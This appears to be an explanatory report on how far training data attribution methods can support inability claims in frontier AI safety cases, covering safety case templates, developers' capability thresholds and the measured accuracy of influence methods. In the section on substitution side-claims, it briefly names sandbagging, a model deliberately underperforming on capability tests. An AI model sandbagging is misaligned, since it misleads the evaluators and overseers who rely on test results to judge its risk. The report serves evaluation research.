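# How much weight training data attribution can carry in a frontier AI safety case

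## Inability claims and what attribution can be asked to show

Training data attribution methods estimate which training examples caused an AI model to behave as it does. A large language model learns from trillions of words of text, and nobody can tell by reading that text which parts gave the model a particular skill. An attribution method gives each training example an influence score for one chosen behaviour. Developers use these scores for everyday tasks such as tracing a false statement to its source or picking better training data. The scores could also serve as safety evidence. A developer who wants to show that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon might report that the model did not learn how from any of its training data.

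How far attribution evidence should persuade an outside evaluator depends on the argument it is part of. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that developers present such arguments as safety cases. The relevant safety cases here make an inability claim, the claim that a model cannot do a specified dangerous thing even without safeguards.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to accidents of the 1960s to 1980s, after which critics doubted that following product design rules made developers assess the safety of their systems thoroughly. It recommends the same practice for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The developer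 writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, so an uninformative attribution result does not help the developer. Some critics think safety cases create a false sense of assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well they work.

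*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, sets out what an inability case might look like for cyberattacks. The template consists of claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters. Claims are statements about the system, vague at the top and specific at the bottom. Evidence, such as a test result or an expert's opinion, supports the lowest claims, and arguments connect each level to the next. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them may fail. Goemans and colleagues want developers to include the defeaters in the case so that reviewers can see them.

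Nobody can directly test the top claim, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, so the template splits it into smaller claims, which is called decomposition. One branch covers conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, and another covers novel attacks. Under the conventional branch, the developer lists risk models, each of which combines a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. For example, a technical non-expert might use the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer need not cover every scenario but should cover the easiest ones, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to be a concern in other scenarios. Each decomposition also needs a side-claim that the smaller claims together cover the original one. This is hard to support for risk models, since governments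 may keep some methods of attack secret.

Even the claim about the non-expert and the power grid still cannot be tested directly, so in the template the developer replaces it with a measurable claim, a step called substitution. The original claim is that the model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer instead claims that the model scores below the apprentice's level on a set of capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver proves success by finding a string hidden in the target system.

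The swap holds only under three conditions, which the template again writes out as side-claims. Performance on the challenges must predict success in the real setting. The pass mark must match what real apprentices score without the model, ideally measured in experiments with people. And the testers must have drawn out as much of the model's capability as the risk model requires, through prompting, tools or fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples). Researchers call this capability elicitation. Each condition has its own defeaters. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on. A state with a private database of vulnerabilities may fine-tune the model better than any evaluator could. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

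Goemans and colleagues treat novel attacks in a separate branch because they doubt that anyone can foresee the relevant scenarios. Under that branch, the developer monitors for new kinds of attack after release and commits to revising the case or taking the model offline. They also list a defeater for this branch, which is that harm may occur faster than monitoring can detect it.

The template's claims are either true or false, although Goemans and colleagues expect real developers to hold them with varying confidence. Its threshold for acceptable risk is qualitative because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. Buhl and colleagues give a number in their own sketch, a chance of less than one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more, but they offer the sketch only as an illustration.

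### Where developers still claim inability

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers largely relied on inability arguments, explicit or implicit, for the systems of the day. Developers can no longer make this argument about cyberattacks for the strongest models, because it requires them to rule out the capability. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

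Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, now relies on safeguards for general release. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Goemans and colleagues would call the argument for Fable a control argument, in which the system cannot do the dangerous thing given its safeguards. They distinguish it from a trustworthiness argument, in which the system could do the dangerous thing but consistently will not.

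The inability claim still holds in part for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy known weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 has these capabilities, and treats it as though it does. It therefore makes no inability claim for CB-1 and relies on protections such as classifiers that screen conversations in real time.

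A model crosses the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons, by functionally substituting for the scarce experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic has determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it, citing weak novel ideation, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. This determination draws heavily on exercises in which people work with the model, and *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, highlights this dependence on human-intensive evaluations. Anthropic also applies expanded biology safeguards to the model, so its release does not rest on inability alone.

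Anthropic's claims about what its models cannot do have narrowed over the year. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet give uplift (a real gain in ability) to well-resourced actors pursuing novel weapons. It rated the overall risk as low, with substantial uncertainty. In June, Anthropic still placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors.

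The wording of the threshold then changed from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In August, Anthropic held that its models may provide significant uplift but still do not meet the new threshold, a position that would have been hard to maintain under the old wording.

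Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, finds the new wording reasonable as a main scenario, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he worries about considering only whether a model can replace experts, when it might help in other ways. By November he was writing about Mythos 5.2, and in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model stays below CB-2 but complained that nobody outside the company knows what higher score would have crossed that threshold. Without a stated cutoff, reviewers cannot judge whether attribution results, or any other evidence, support the claim that a model is below CB-2.

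Developers may soon want new kinds of evidence. Axios quotes Anthropic as admitting, about an unreleased internal model, that the company's most concrete task-based evaluations no longer capture increases in capability. When evaluations can't distinguish between models, training data is an obvious next source of evidence.

### What attribution measures

Attribution rests on a counterfactual: what would the model do had it not seen this? To make that precise, take a training set D, a group of examples S inside it, and a behaviour q written as a measurable quantity. Researchers call q the query. A typical query is the model's loss on a set of test answers, a number that falls as the model comes to find those answers more probable. Then

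effect of S on q = q(model trained on D) − q(model trained on D without S)

If leaving S out raises the loss, the effect is negative, meaning S made the model more likely to give those answers. Training also involves random choices, so a fair comparison averages over several training runs with S and several without it. Developers will not retrain a frontier model for every document they want to study, so practical methods estimate the difference without retraining.

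Text matching and membership inference are easy to mistake for attribution. Suppose a model gives good advice about an industrial controller, and its training data contains the controller's manual and forty forum posts that explain the same procedure in other words. Text matching searches the training data for passages that share wording with the model's answer. It would find the manual if the answer quoted it, but it would miss the forum posts even if the model had learned the procedure entirely from them. Membership inference tests statistically whether a given document was in the training set. It could confirm that the manual was there, but not whether the manual affected the answer.

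The controller example also shows how attribution itself can mislead. If the developer leaves out only the manual, the model still learns the procedure from the forum posts, so the manual's effect is close to zero. The effect of each post is close to zero for the same reason. If the developer leaves out all forty-one documents together, the advice may well disappear. A developer could therefore truthfully report that no single document had a material influence on a capability that came entirely from the training data.

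A null attribution result is a developer's report that it found no training data that materially supported the dangerous capability. To interpret one, an evaluator has to know which groups of documents the developer considered leaving out, and how it chose them. A search over single documents would miss the forty-one documents.

Attribution also adds proxies to a safety case that already relies on one. The cyber template uses a test score as a proxy for a real-world capability. With attribution, the case also uses a query as a proxy for the test score and an estimate as a proxy for actually retraining the model. Each proxy needs its own side-claim and evidence, and a fault in any one proxy means the influence scores are no longer evidence about the danger.

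### Four claims a developer might attach to it

The cyber template draws most of its evidence from how the model performs on tasks. A developer could also use evidence from the training data to support at least four claims, which vary widely in strength. In the table, X is the dangerous capability, and the filtering record documents what the developer removed from the training data, the rules used, and the measured error of the filtering.

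| Claim | Evidence | Assumption joining them | Most obvious defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) No training material materially supports X | A null attribution result for queries that stand for X | If training gave the model X, some document or group the method scored would show a high influence | The model assembles X from a great deal of general material, each piece too weak to flag |
| (b) The filter removed the material that mattered | The filtering record, together with attribution on a comparison model that learned from unfiltered data | Both models would learn X from the same kinds of material | Other documents that passed the filter restate what it took out |
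| (c) The remaining test score comes from harmless material or test-taking shortcuts | High influence scores for ordinary textbooks, leaked answers or practice questions | A score with such origins does not reflect X | The harmless material taught the real skill |
| (d) A capability that testers found traces to named sources the developer can remove | A ranked list of influential sources | Nothing else would supply the capability once those sources were gone | Redundant sources remain, or users supply the material themselves |

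Claim (a) comes closest to the inability claim but does not establish it. Even if nothing in the data taught X, a model that reasons well may work out how to do X. Anthropic's reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 concern judgement, calibration and the ability to come up with new ideas, which are not facts that a model picks up from an identifiable document. A null attribution result for novel-weapons queries would therefore be about equally unsurprising whether the model lacked these qualities or had acquired them from a wide range of material on science and problem-solving.

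Attribution should have more to find when the danger lies in specific knowledge, such as how to produce a known agent. CB-1 covers this kind of danger, and Anthropic no longer claims inability there for its strongest models. Claim (a) therefore best suits a weaker model, or one whose developer has filtered its data heavily. An evaluator should be suspicious of the claim in a safety case where the danger lies in expert judgement.

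Attribution is hard to apply to claim (b) because it can score only documents the model trained on, and the filter has removed the relevant ones. To score those documents, the developer needs a second model that did train on them, which will usually be smaller and cheaper than the one in the safety case. The defeater is also plausible, because wherever a developer uses synthetic text, a filter may catch an original document and let through a paraphrase that another model wrote. Anthropic, for example, describes the training data of Mythos 5.1 as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated.

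Claim (c) contains two claims, and only one of them helps the safety case. If leaked answers explain a high score, the score overstates what the model can do, and the developer has a reason to discount it. If an undergraduate virology textbook explains the score, the model has still learned virology, however harmless the source. Before looking at any influence scores, a reviewer should ask the developer to separate the two claims.

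Developers will be strongly tempted to blur them, because claim (c) comes into play after a bad test result. On one virology test that includes images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Anthropic counts a score at or above the expert average as notable and does not try to explain this result away. A developer that still wanted to make an inability claim after such a result would have to argue something like claim (c), and would have a strong incentive to stop searching once it found an innocent explanation.

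Under claim (d), the present model has the capability, but a successor trained without particular sources will lack it. This is the easiest of the four claims to check, because the developer can remove the sources, retrain and test the new model. Its weakness is the one in the controller example, where removing the manual leaves forty forum posts in the training data. Even if the training set is clean, a user can paste the manual into the conversation, or a model with web access can find it.

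### The removal test

How accurate attribution must be depends on how much the safety case relies on it. A reviewer can test this by removing the attribution result and checking whether the remaining evidence still supports the conclusion. If it does, the attribution result is supporting evidence that adds confidence. If it doesn't, the result is decisive, and its errors become errors in the safety judgement.

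If a model stays well below the threshold after independent testers have tried hard to elicit the capability, a null attribution result makes the developer's inability claim a little more secure, but the claim would stand without it. A developer whose model scores above the threshold depends on attribution much more if it argues that leaked answers account for the excess, because without the attribution only a failing score remains. Either developer may describe attribution as "additional context", but that label should not affect the reviewer's assessment.

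Claim (d)'s reliance on attribution depends on what the developer does next. If the developer only lists the sources and promises that removing them would work, attribution is the only evidence for that promise. But if the developer removes them, retrains the model and repeats the elicitation, the new test results support the claim, and a reviewer can ignore the attribution used to find the sources. Similarly, direct capability tests on filtered and unfiltered models make claim (b) much less dependent on influence scores.

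Claim (a) needs the most monitoring because it can go from supporting to decisive without any change to its wording. A null result that was first added to supplement a strong testing programme becomes more important each time a test saturates or the developer drops an expensive exercise. Anthropic notes that for some models that do not push the frontier, it may omit high-effort investigations such as uplift trials because they are unlikely to change the assessment. That is reasonable, but if the case then relied on an old attribution result instead, its structure would differ from the one reviewers approved. Reviewers should therefore repeat the removal test whenever other evidence is dropped from the case.

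Deleting one exhibit at a time from a safety case can mislead for the same reason that leaving out one document from the training data can. Suppose a case contains a mediocre elicitation effort and a null attribution result. If a reviewer deletes either one, the other still seems to support the claim. Neither exhibit looks decisive, but deleting both leaves no case. And if the developer built both on the same set of test questions, a badly chosen set is enough to undermine both.

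## How attribution methods compute influence and how accurate they are

Attribution methods differ enormously in how well their influence scores predict what would happen if the developer removed the data and trained the model again. The most accurate method predicts the outcome almost perfectly in small fine-tuning experiments, but the methods that researchers have run over whole pretraining corpora, the general text from which a model first learns, predict it poorly.

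### Retraining without each example

Leave-one-out retraining is the exact way to measure one document's influence. It applies the with-and-without comparison from the previous section to a single document. The web-text dataset in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) contains 365 million passages and documents, so retraining once for each would take 365 million more training runs.

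Even with unlimited computing power, the random choices in training would usually change the model's behavior on the query by more than removing one document does. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, found that every method they tested agreed much less well with retraining when they removed a single example than when they removed larger groups. Researchers therefore mostly check attribution on groups of examples.

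### The influence function

An influence function estimates how removing one training example would change a model, without retraining it. It calculates how the trained model would shift if the example's weight in training changed very slightly, then extrapolates to removing the example.

Let the training set contain N examples, let θ stand for all the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and let L(z, θ) be the loss on an example z. Training looks for the parameters θ* that make the average loss J(θ) as small as possible. Now give one example z an extra weight ε, so that training minimises

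J(θ) + (ε/N) L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 0 gives the original problem. Setting it to −1 cancels the example's own term in the average, which removes it. At the minimum, the slope is zero in every direction:

∇J(θ) + (ε/N) ∇L(z, θ) = 0

This has to stay true as ε changes, so the parameters must move to compensate. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + (1/N) ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −(1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

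Removal means ε = −1, so the parameters change by roughly (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*). Multiplying that by the query's own sensitivity to the parameters gives the influence function:

q(without z) − q(with z) ≈ (1/N) ∇q(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ*) is a list with one number per parameter, giving how fast the loss on z changes as that parameter changes. ∇q(θ*) is the same list for the query. The raised T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up, so the result is large when the example and the query pull on the same parameters. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives more weight to flat directions, where the rest of the data does little to hold the parameters in place. If q is a loss, a positive result means that the model does worse without z, so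 z helped. (The definition of an effect in the previous section subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.)

To illustrate the formula, suppose a model fits a single parameter θ to the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, with loss ½(θ − x)² on each value x. The best fit is the mean, 3. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the value 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 will change θ by −3/4, to 2.25. Refitting without the 6 gives the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2. The predicted change is in the right direction but a quarter too small, because the removed value is a quarter of the data. With millions of values, the error would be negligible.

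Language models violate the derivation's assumptions in more serious ways. The derivation assumes that a single best θ* exists and that training reached it, but developers usually stop training earlier. The loss also has directions that are flat or curve downwards, which leaves H without a usable inverse. Researchers repair this by adding a constant to the diagonal of H, which is called damping, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such repairs move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. H is also far too big to use directly, with 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters, so every practical method replaces it with something smaller.

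### Methods that use one checkpoint

The cheapest methods need the training data and one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters, normally the final one.

EK-FAC handles each layer of the network separately and approximates the layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its exact block of the Hessian would have about 280 trillion entries. The two small matrices together have about 34 million. The approximation introduces an error that remains however much data the developer uses to fit the matrices.

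*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters, and it used EK-FAC. It validated the scores against a proxy objective, not by retraining. The four models it analyzed were smaller than the model behind the AI assistant whose answers it studied. Because the patterns of influence varied a lot with model size, it left open how far its conclusions applied to the full-sized model. Likewise, if a safety case relies on attribution computed on a smaller stand-in model, the results may not apply to the full-sized one.

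TrackStar uses random projection to compress each example's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, corrects for curvature using only the compressed gradients, and scales the results to the same magnitude. The developer stores them as an index and can look up a new query without reprocessing the corpus. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, which introduced TrackStar, applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The computation required grows only in proportion to the size of the model and the data.

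### Methods that follow the training run

The alternative, called unrolling, traces the effect of an example z through training itself. If the model hadn't seen z at a given step, its parameters after that step would be slightly different. Each later step t multiplies this difference by (I − ηₜHₜ), where I is the identity matrix, ηₜ is the learning rate and Hₜ is the curvature of the loss at that point. Later training therefore wipes out the difference in sharply curved directions and preserves it in flat ones. The difference that remains at the end of training is the effect of z on the finished model.

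Unrolling doesn't assume that training converged, and it accounts for when the model saw each example. Exact unrolling, however, needs the model's state at every training step. SOURCE, Bae and colleagues' method, instead divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. In their main experiments, six checkpoints grouped into three segments were enough. SOURCE takes roughly as much compute as running EK-FAC once per checkpoint. Its advantage was clearest for models whose training stopped early and for models trained on one dataset and then another. Influence functions cannot separate such stages, which matters because developers train frontier models in several stages. But a developer who kept only the final checkpoint cannot run SOURCE.

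*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. It trains the model, then works backwards from the query through every update, adding up each example's contribution. It saves a few of the model's states during training and recomputes the rest, which requires reproducing the run exactly. To do that, the developer needs the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice.

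Training must also be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the result. Many standard training routines are not smooth. One workaround is to start the attribution a few hundred steps into the run, but the earliest data then gets no scores. Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

MAGIC estimates how a particular model would have turned out if the developer had trained it on different data with the same starting parameters and data order, whereas most methods estimate how a model would turn out on average if trained afresh. MAGIC's estimate suits a claim about a model the developer has already built. A developer who promises that a successor will lack a capability once certain sources are removed from the training data needs the average instead.

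### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They remove random subsets of the training data, retrain the model at least once without each subset, and record its output on the query each time. They also predict each result by adding up the influence scores of the removed examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, usually averaged over many queries. It is 1 when the two rankings match exactly and about 0 when the predictions are no better than chance.

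Suppose a developer removes five subsets in turn and the loss on one query rises as follows.

| Subset removed | Predicted rise in loss | Predicted rank | Actual rise in loss | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| B | 0.04 | 2 | 0.10 | 3 |
| C | 0.03 | 3 | 0.20 | 2 |
| D | 0.02 | 4 | 0.02 | 5 |
| E | 0.01 | 5 | 0.06 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the squares of those differences add up to 4. The rank correlation is therefore 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8.

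The method earns this good score even though it predicted a rise of 0.05 for subset A and the actual rise was eight times larger. The LDS does not measure the size of the changes, but a null attribution result is a claim about size. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale EK-FAC's predictions to plot them against the true losses, because the predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude. A reviewer should ask to see predicted and actual changes in the original units as well as the LDS. Because the subsets are random, the score describes the bulk of the data better than the handful of documents a safety case may depend on. Converting the score into a miss rate takes further tests.

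### Four methods on the same test

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four attribution methods using the same experimental design. Bergson is an open-source library that implements all four. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then attributed 50 queries to the training data and checked the methods' predictions against 400 retrained models.

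| Method | What the developer must have saved | Main cost | LDS (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | Final checkpoint, optimiser statistics, training data | A few passes over the data, then cheap queries | 0.184 ± 0.015 |
| EK-FAC | Final checkpoint, training data | Fitting the curvature, then a gradient for every example | 0.257 ± 0.015 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints, learning rates, training data | EK-FAC's cost times the number of checkpoints | 0.387 ± 0.039 |
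| MAGIC | Everything needed to replay the run exactly | Three to five training runs per query | 0.983 ± 0.005 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for. By this measure, TrackStar accounts for about 3% of the variation in rank among the retrained models, EK-FAC for 7%, SOURCE for 15% and MAGIC for 97%. A TrackStar score carries some information, but too little to support a judgement about a single query.

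The scores for MAGIC, SOURCE and EK-FAC are close to those reported in the papers that introduced MAGIC and SOURCE. Ilyas and Engstrom also tested MAGIC on Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, by fine-tuning a small set of added parameters. When they removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC reached a correlation of 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because a straight-line estimate is accurate only for datasets close to the original.

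Quirke and colleagues, who developed the library, suggest unrolled differentiation for ambitious filtering of safety-relevant data, where accuracy is crucial. MAGIC belongs to this family of methods, and they used it to attribute biosecurity knowledge in a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. A safety case that followed their suggestion would use the method that is hardest to run on a frontier model's pretraining.

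### Why the methods that scale are the weak ones

TrackStar and EK-FAC keep computation manageable by discarding information. Both ignore how the model reached its final state and replace the true curvature with a simpler structure. TrackStar also discards most of each gradient, and Quirke and colleagues consider its low score consistent with that compression. With either method, the developer processes the corpus once and can then run many queries against it. MAGIC must repeat its computation for every query, so a safety case with 50 queries would need as much compute as 150 to 250 training runs, which no developer will devote to this for a frontier model.

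Spending more might not make attribution more accurate. MAGIC's near-perfect results come from fine-tuning, so Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested it on models trained from scratch. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic, then tested them on sums that combined operations in an order the training data never used. On the full run of the smaller model, MAGIC broke down numerically. The quantity it carries backwards through training grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over 30,518 steps, and 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers. Capping the growth made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 in one run and 0.168 in another, neither distinguishable from chance with 12 retrained subsets each.

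MAGIC did work over short stretches. Across four windows of 100 training steps in the larger model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. When Lee and colleagues extended a window to 400 steps in the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08, but the batch size also changed, so the length may not be the only cause. A developer could validate a few such windows in a long run, but the scores would cover only the data the model saw in those windows.

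*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why unrolling becomes less accurate as training gets longer. The paper tests a form of unrolling that takes less compute, comparing its estimates with the actual effect of dropping one example from one training step. The method treats a curved path as straight, so each step adds a small error, and the errors build up until training ends. Higher learning rates make each error larger. For Llama 3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.665 at the lowest learning rate tested and 0.276 at a rate twelve times higher. Pretraining is a hard case because it is very long and developers generally run it at higher learning rates than fine-tuning.

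Some of the error is avoidable. Earlier unrolling methods assumed a simple update rule, but most developers train with a more complicated one, AdamW. When Deng and colleagues used AdamW's rule in the formula, the correlation for GPT-2 rose from 0.372 to 0.734 at the highest learning rate they tested. A reviewer can check for this mismatch without running any computations, by asking whether the attribution formula matches the optimiser the developer used.

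Two other results from Lee and colleagues matter for interpreting null attribution results. When they changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser and scored the same blocks of text again, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (between −0.01 and 0.09), so a ranking that is accurate for one training run can be useless for the next. The pattern across kinds of data, such as worked examples or computer code, did repeat.

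The other result shows that a developer who averages scores could report almost no net influence for data the model needs. Worked examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so their average score was close to zero. Yet when Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples from a later stretch of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of data at random. Part of that effect may come from format, since the worked examples were laid out like the test.

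### The dispute over large language models

Researchers disagree about whether influence functions work on large language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues concluded that they mostly don't. In their most relevant experiment, they fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples. This raised the rate at which Llama 2 complied with harmful prompts from 0.24% to 90.48%, while fine-tuning on the ordinary examples alone raised it only to 0.48%, so the harmful examples caused the increase. Li and colleagues then checked whether each attribution method gave a harmful example the top score.

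When harmful examples made up half the data, the influence methods were right at least 82% of the time. When they made up 8%, accuracy on Llama 2 fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, while a much simpler technique, comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, was right 97.7% of the time. Dangerous documents make up far less than 8% of any pretraining corpus, so the influence methods' drop in accuracy is discouraging for safety cases. On Mistral, the simpler technique nearly always ranked a harmful example first, but only about 16% of its top 20 were harmful. To rely on a null attribution result, a safety case needs a method that finds closer to all the harmful examples, which is much harder than finding one.

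Li and colleagues give three reasons for the poor results: approximations of the inverse Hessian are inaccurate at this scale, fine-tuning may not have converged, and a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behavior. The third problem is the most fundamental because better approximations would not solve it.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, think that implementation explains part of the failure. Li and colleagues averaged scores over all layers, but Vitel and Chhabra found that the middle attention layers carried a better signal and that combining layers by ranking or voting often beat averaging. However, they used a different test from Li and colleagues. They added noise to the training data for standard language tasks, removed the 30% of examples that scored worst and measured accuracy after retraining. This tests how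 well the scores identify corrupted data, which is useful but very different from tracing a dangerous skill.

Much of the disagreement arises because studies define success differently, and a method can pass one test and fail another. An LDS test checks whether scores predict the result of retraining. Li and colleagues checked whether the top-scoring examples were of the expected kind. Studies that trace facts to training data often check whether the top-scoring documents state the fact in question.

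Sindlinger and colleagues show that the tests can give very different results. To confirm that a model had learned a grammatical pattern or a fact from the sentences containing it, they trained models with and without those sentences. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern or fact. The share reached 86% for one grammatical pattern, found in sentences such as "There are few cars", but for facts it was at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in another. In a model trained on Wikipedia, most of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France.

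Those sentences may still have mattered. A model can learn to favour "Paris" as an answer by seeing the name often. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Sindlinger et al., 2026) found that removing high-scoring sentences that did not contain a grammatical pattern harmed a model's grasp of the pattern more than removing random sentences did. An evaluator who sees a list of seemingly irrelevant documents therefore can't tell whether the method failed or found an unexpected cause. Only retraining can tell the two apart, and it takes a lot of compute. The retraining in that study took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even with small training sets.

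BM25, a standard keyword search, found the right sentences every time for one of the four grammatical patterns, while the best influence method found them 30% of the time. BM25 tied on another pattern and did worse on the other two. Rankings by similarity and by influence tend to overlap, so a developer can use a search that needs little compute to choose candidates for an influence calculation that needs more. But if attribution finds only what a keyword search would have found, it adds little to the filtering record.

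Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found similarly mixed results with *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that covers choosing training data, filtering out toxic content and tracing facts. No method was best on every task, and simple alternatives such as using a language model as a classifier sometimes matched or beat attribution. For the toxicity task, they mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary ones. The attribution methods did substantially worse when the ordinary data included polite refusals of toxic requests, which superficially resemble the unsafe examples. Hazardous biology would pose the same difficulty because it appears alongside a great deal of legitimate biology that uses the same words.

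### Newer methods and larger models

Bayesian influence functions avoid the Hessian. The method in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to a trained model's parameters many times, keeping them close to their original values, and records the losses each time. If the loss on a training example and the loss on the query tend to rise and fall together, the example counts as influential. The score is −Cov(L(z, θ), q(θ)), the negative covariance of the two losses over the sampled models.

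The method works for any differentiable network and needs only one checkpoint. But every sample requires running the model over all the training examples under study, so the method suits small, targeted questions better than whole corpora. In retraining experiments, it matched the best classical influence functions and often beat them, though that is a modest standard given EK-FAC's score in the Bergson comparison. Kreer and colleagues also say that nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose two of the settings. These settings determine how far the samples may stray, so they affect what the score means.

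There is little evidence from larger models, and most of it concerns whether a method will run rather than how accurate it is. On one machine with eight processors, Quirke and colleagues completed EK-FAC on a model with 14 billion parameters and simple gradient matching on one with 72 billion, but they did not test accuracy in those runs. Ruis and colleagues, cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents that supported a fact among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30–55% of cases. An LDS requires hundreds of retrained models, which Jiao and colleagues consider infeasible beyond smaller language models. A developer who attributes a frontier model's pretraining will therefore have to argue from accuracy measured on much smaller models, even though patterns of influence change with model size.

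The many available methods and settings also let a developer choose the result they prefer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could keep trying methods until one supports the claim they want. In a safety case, a developer may be tempted to find no dangerous documents, and a weak method makes this easy because scores that are mostly noise will rarely single one out. The developer should therefore fix the method, the layers and the way of combining scores before seeing any results, and disclose every method it tried.

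## Which error rates to demand and how to measure them

An evaluator who receives a null attribution result needs to know the method's miss rate, which is how often it would have missed training material that mattered. The evaluator also needs the false positive rate, which is the share of irrelevant documents that the method flags. The LDS measures neither, because it compares rankings of whole retrained models. Calculating an error rate requires counting right and wrong decisions about particular documents, which in turn requires a score threshold for flagging a document.

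A method can have a good LDS and a very high miss rate. Suppose 1,000 documents among 400 million teach a dangerous procedure. Each time an LDS test removes a random 1% of the data, it removes about 10 of those documents and 4 million others. The ranking of the retrained models depends mostly on the 4 million, so the method could give all 1,000 dangerous documents a score of zero and still get a good LDS.

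### How each error damages the four claims

Misses are the main danger for claim (a), that no training material supports the dangerous capability. A method that never flagged anything would support this claim whether or not it was true. Misses also undermine claim (b), that the filter removed the material that mattered. If attribution on the unfiltered comparison model overlooks some kind of document, nobody will check whether the filter caught that kind.

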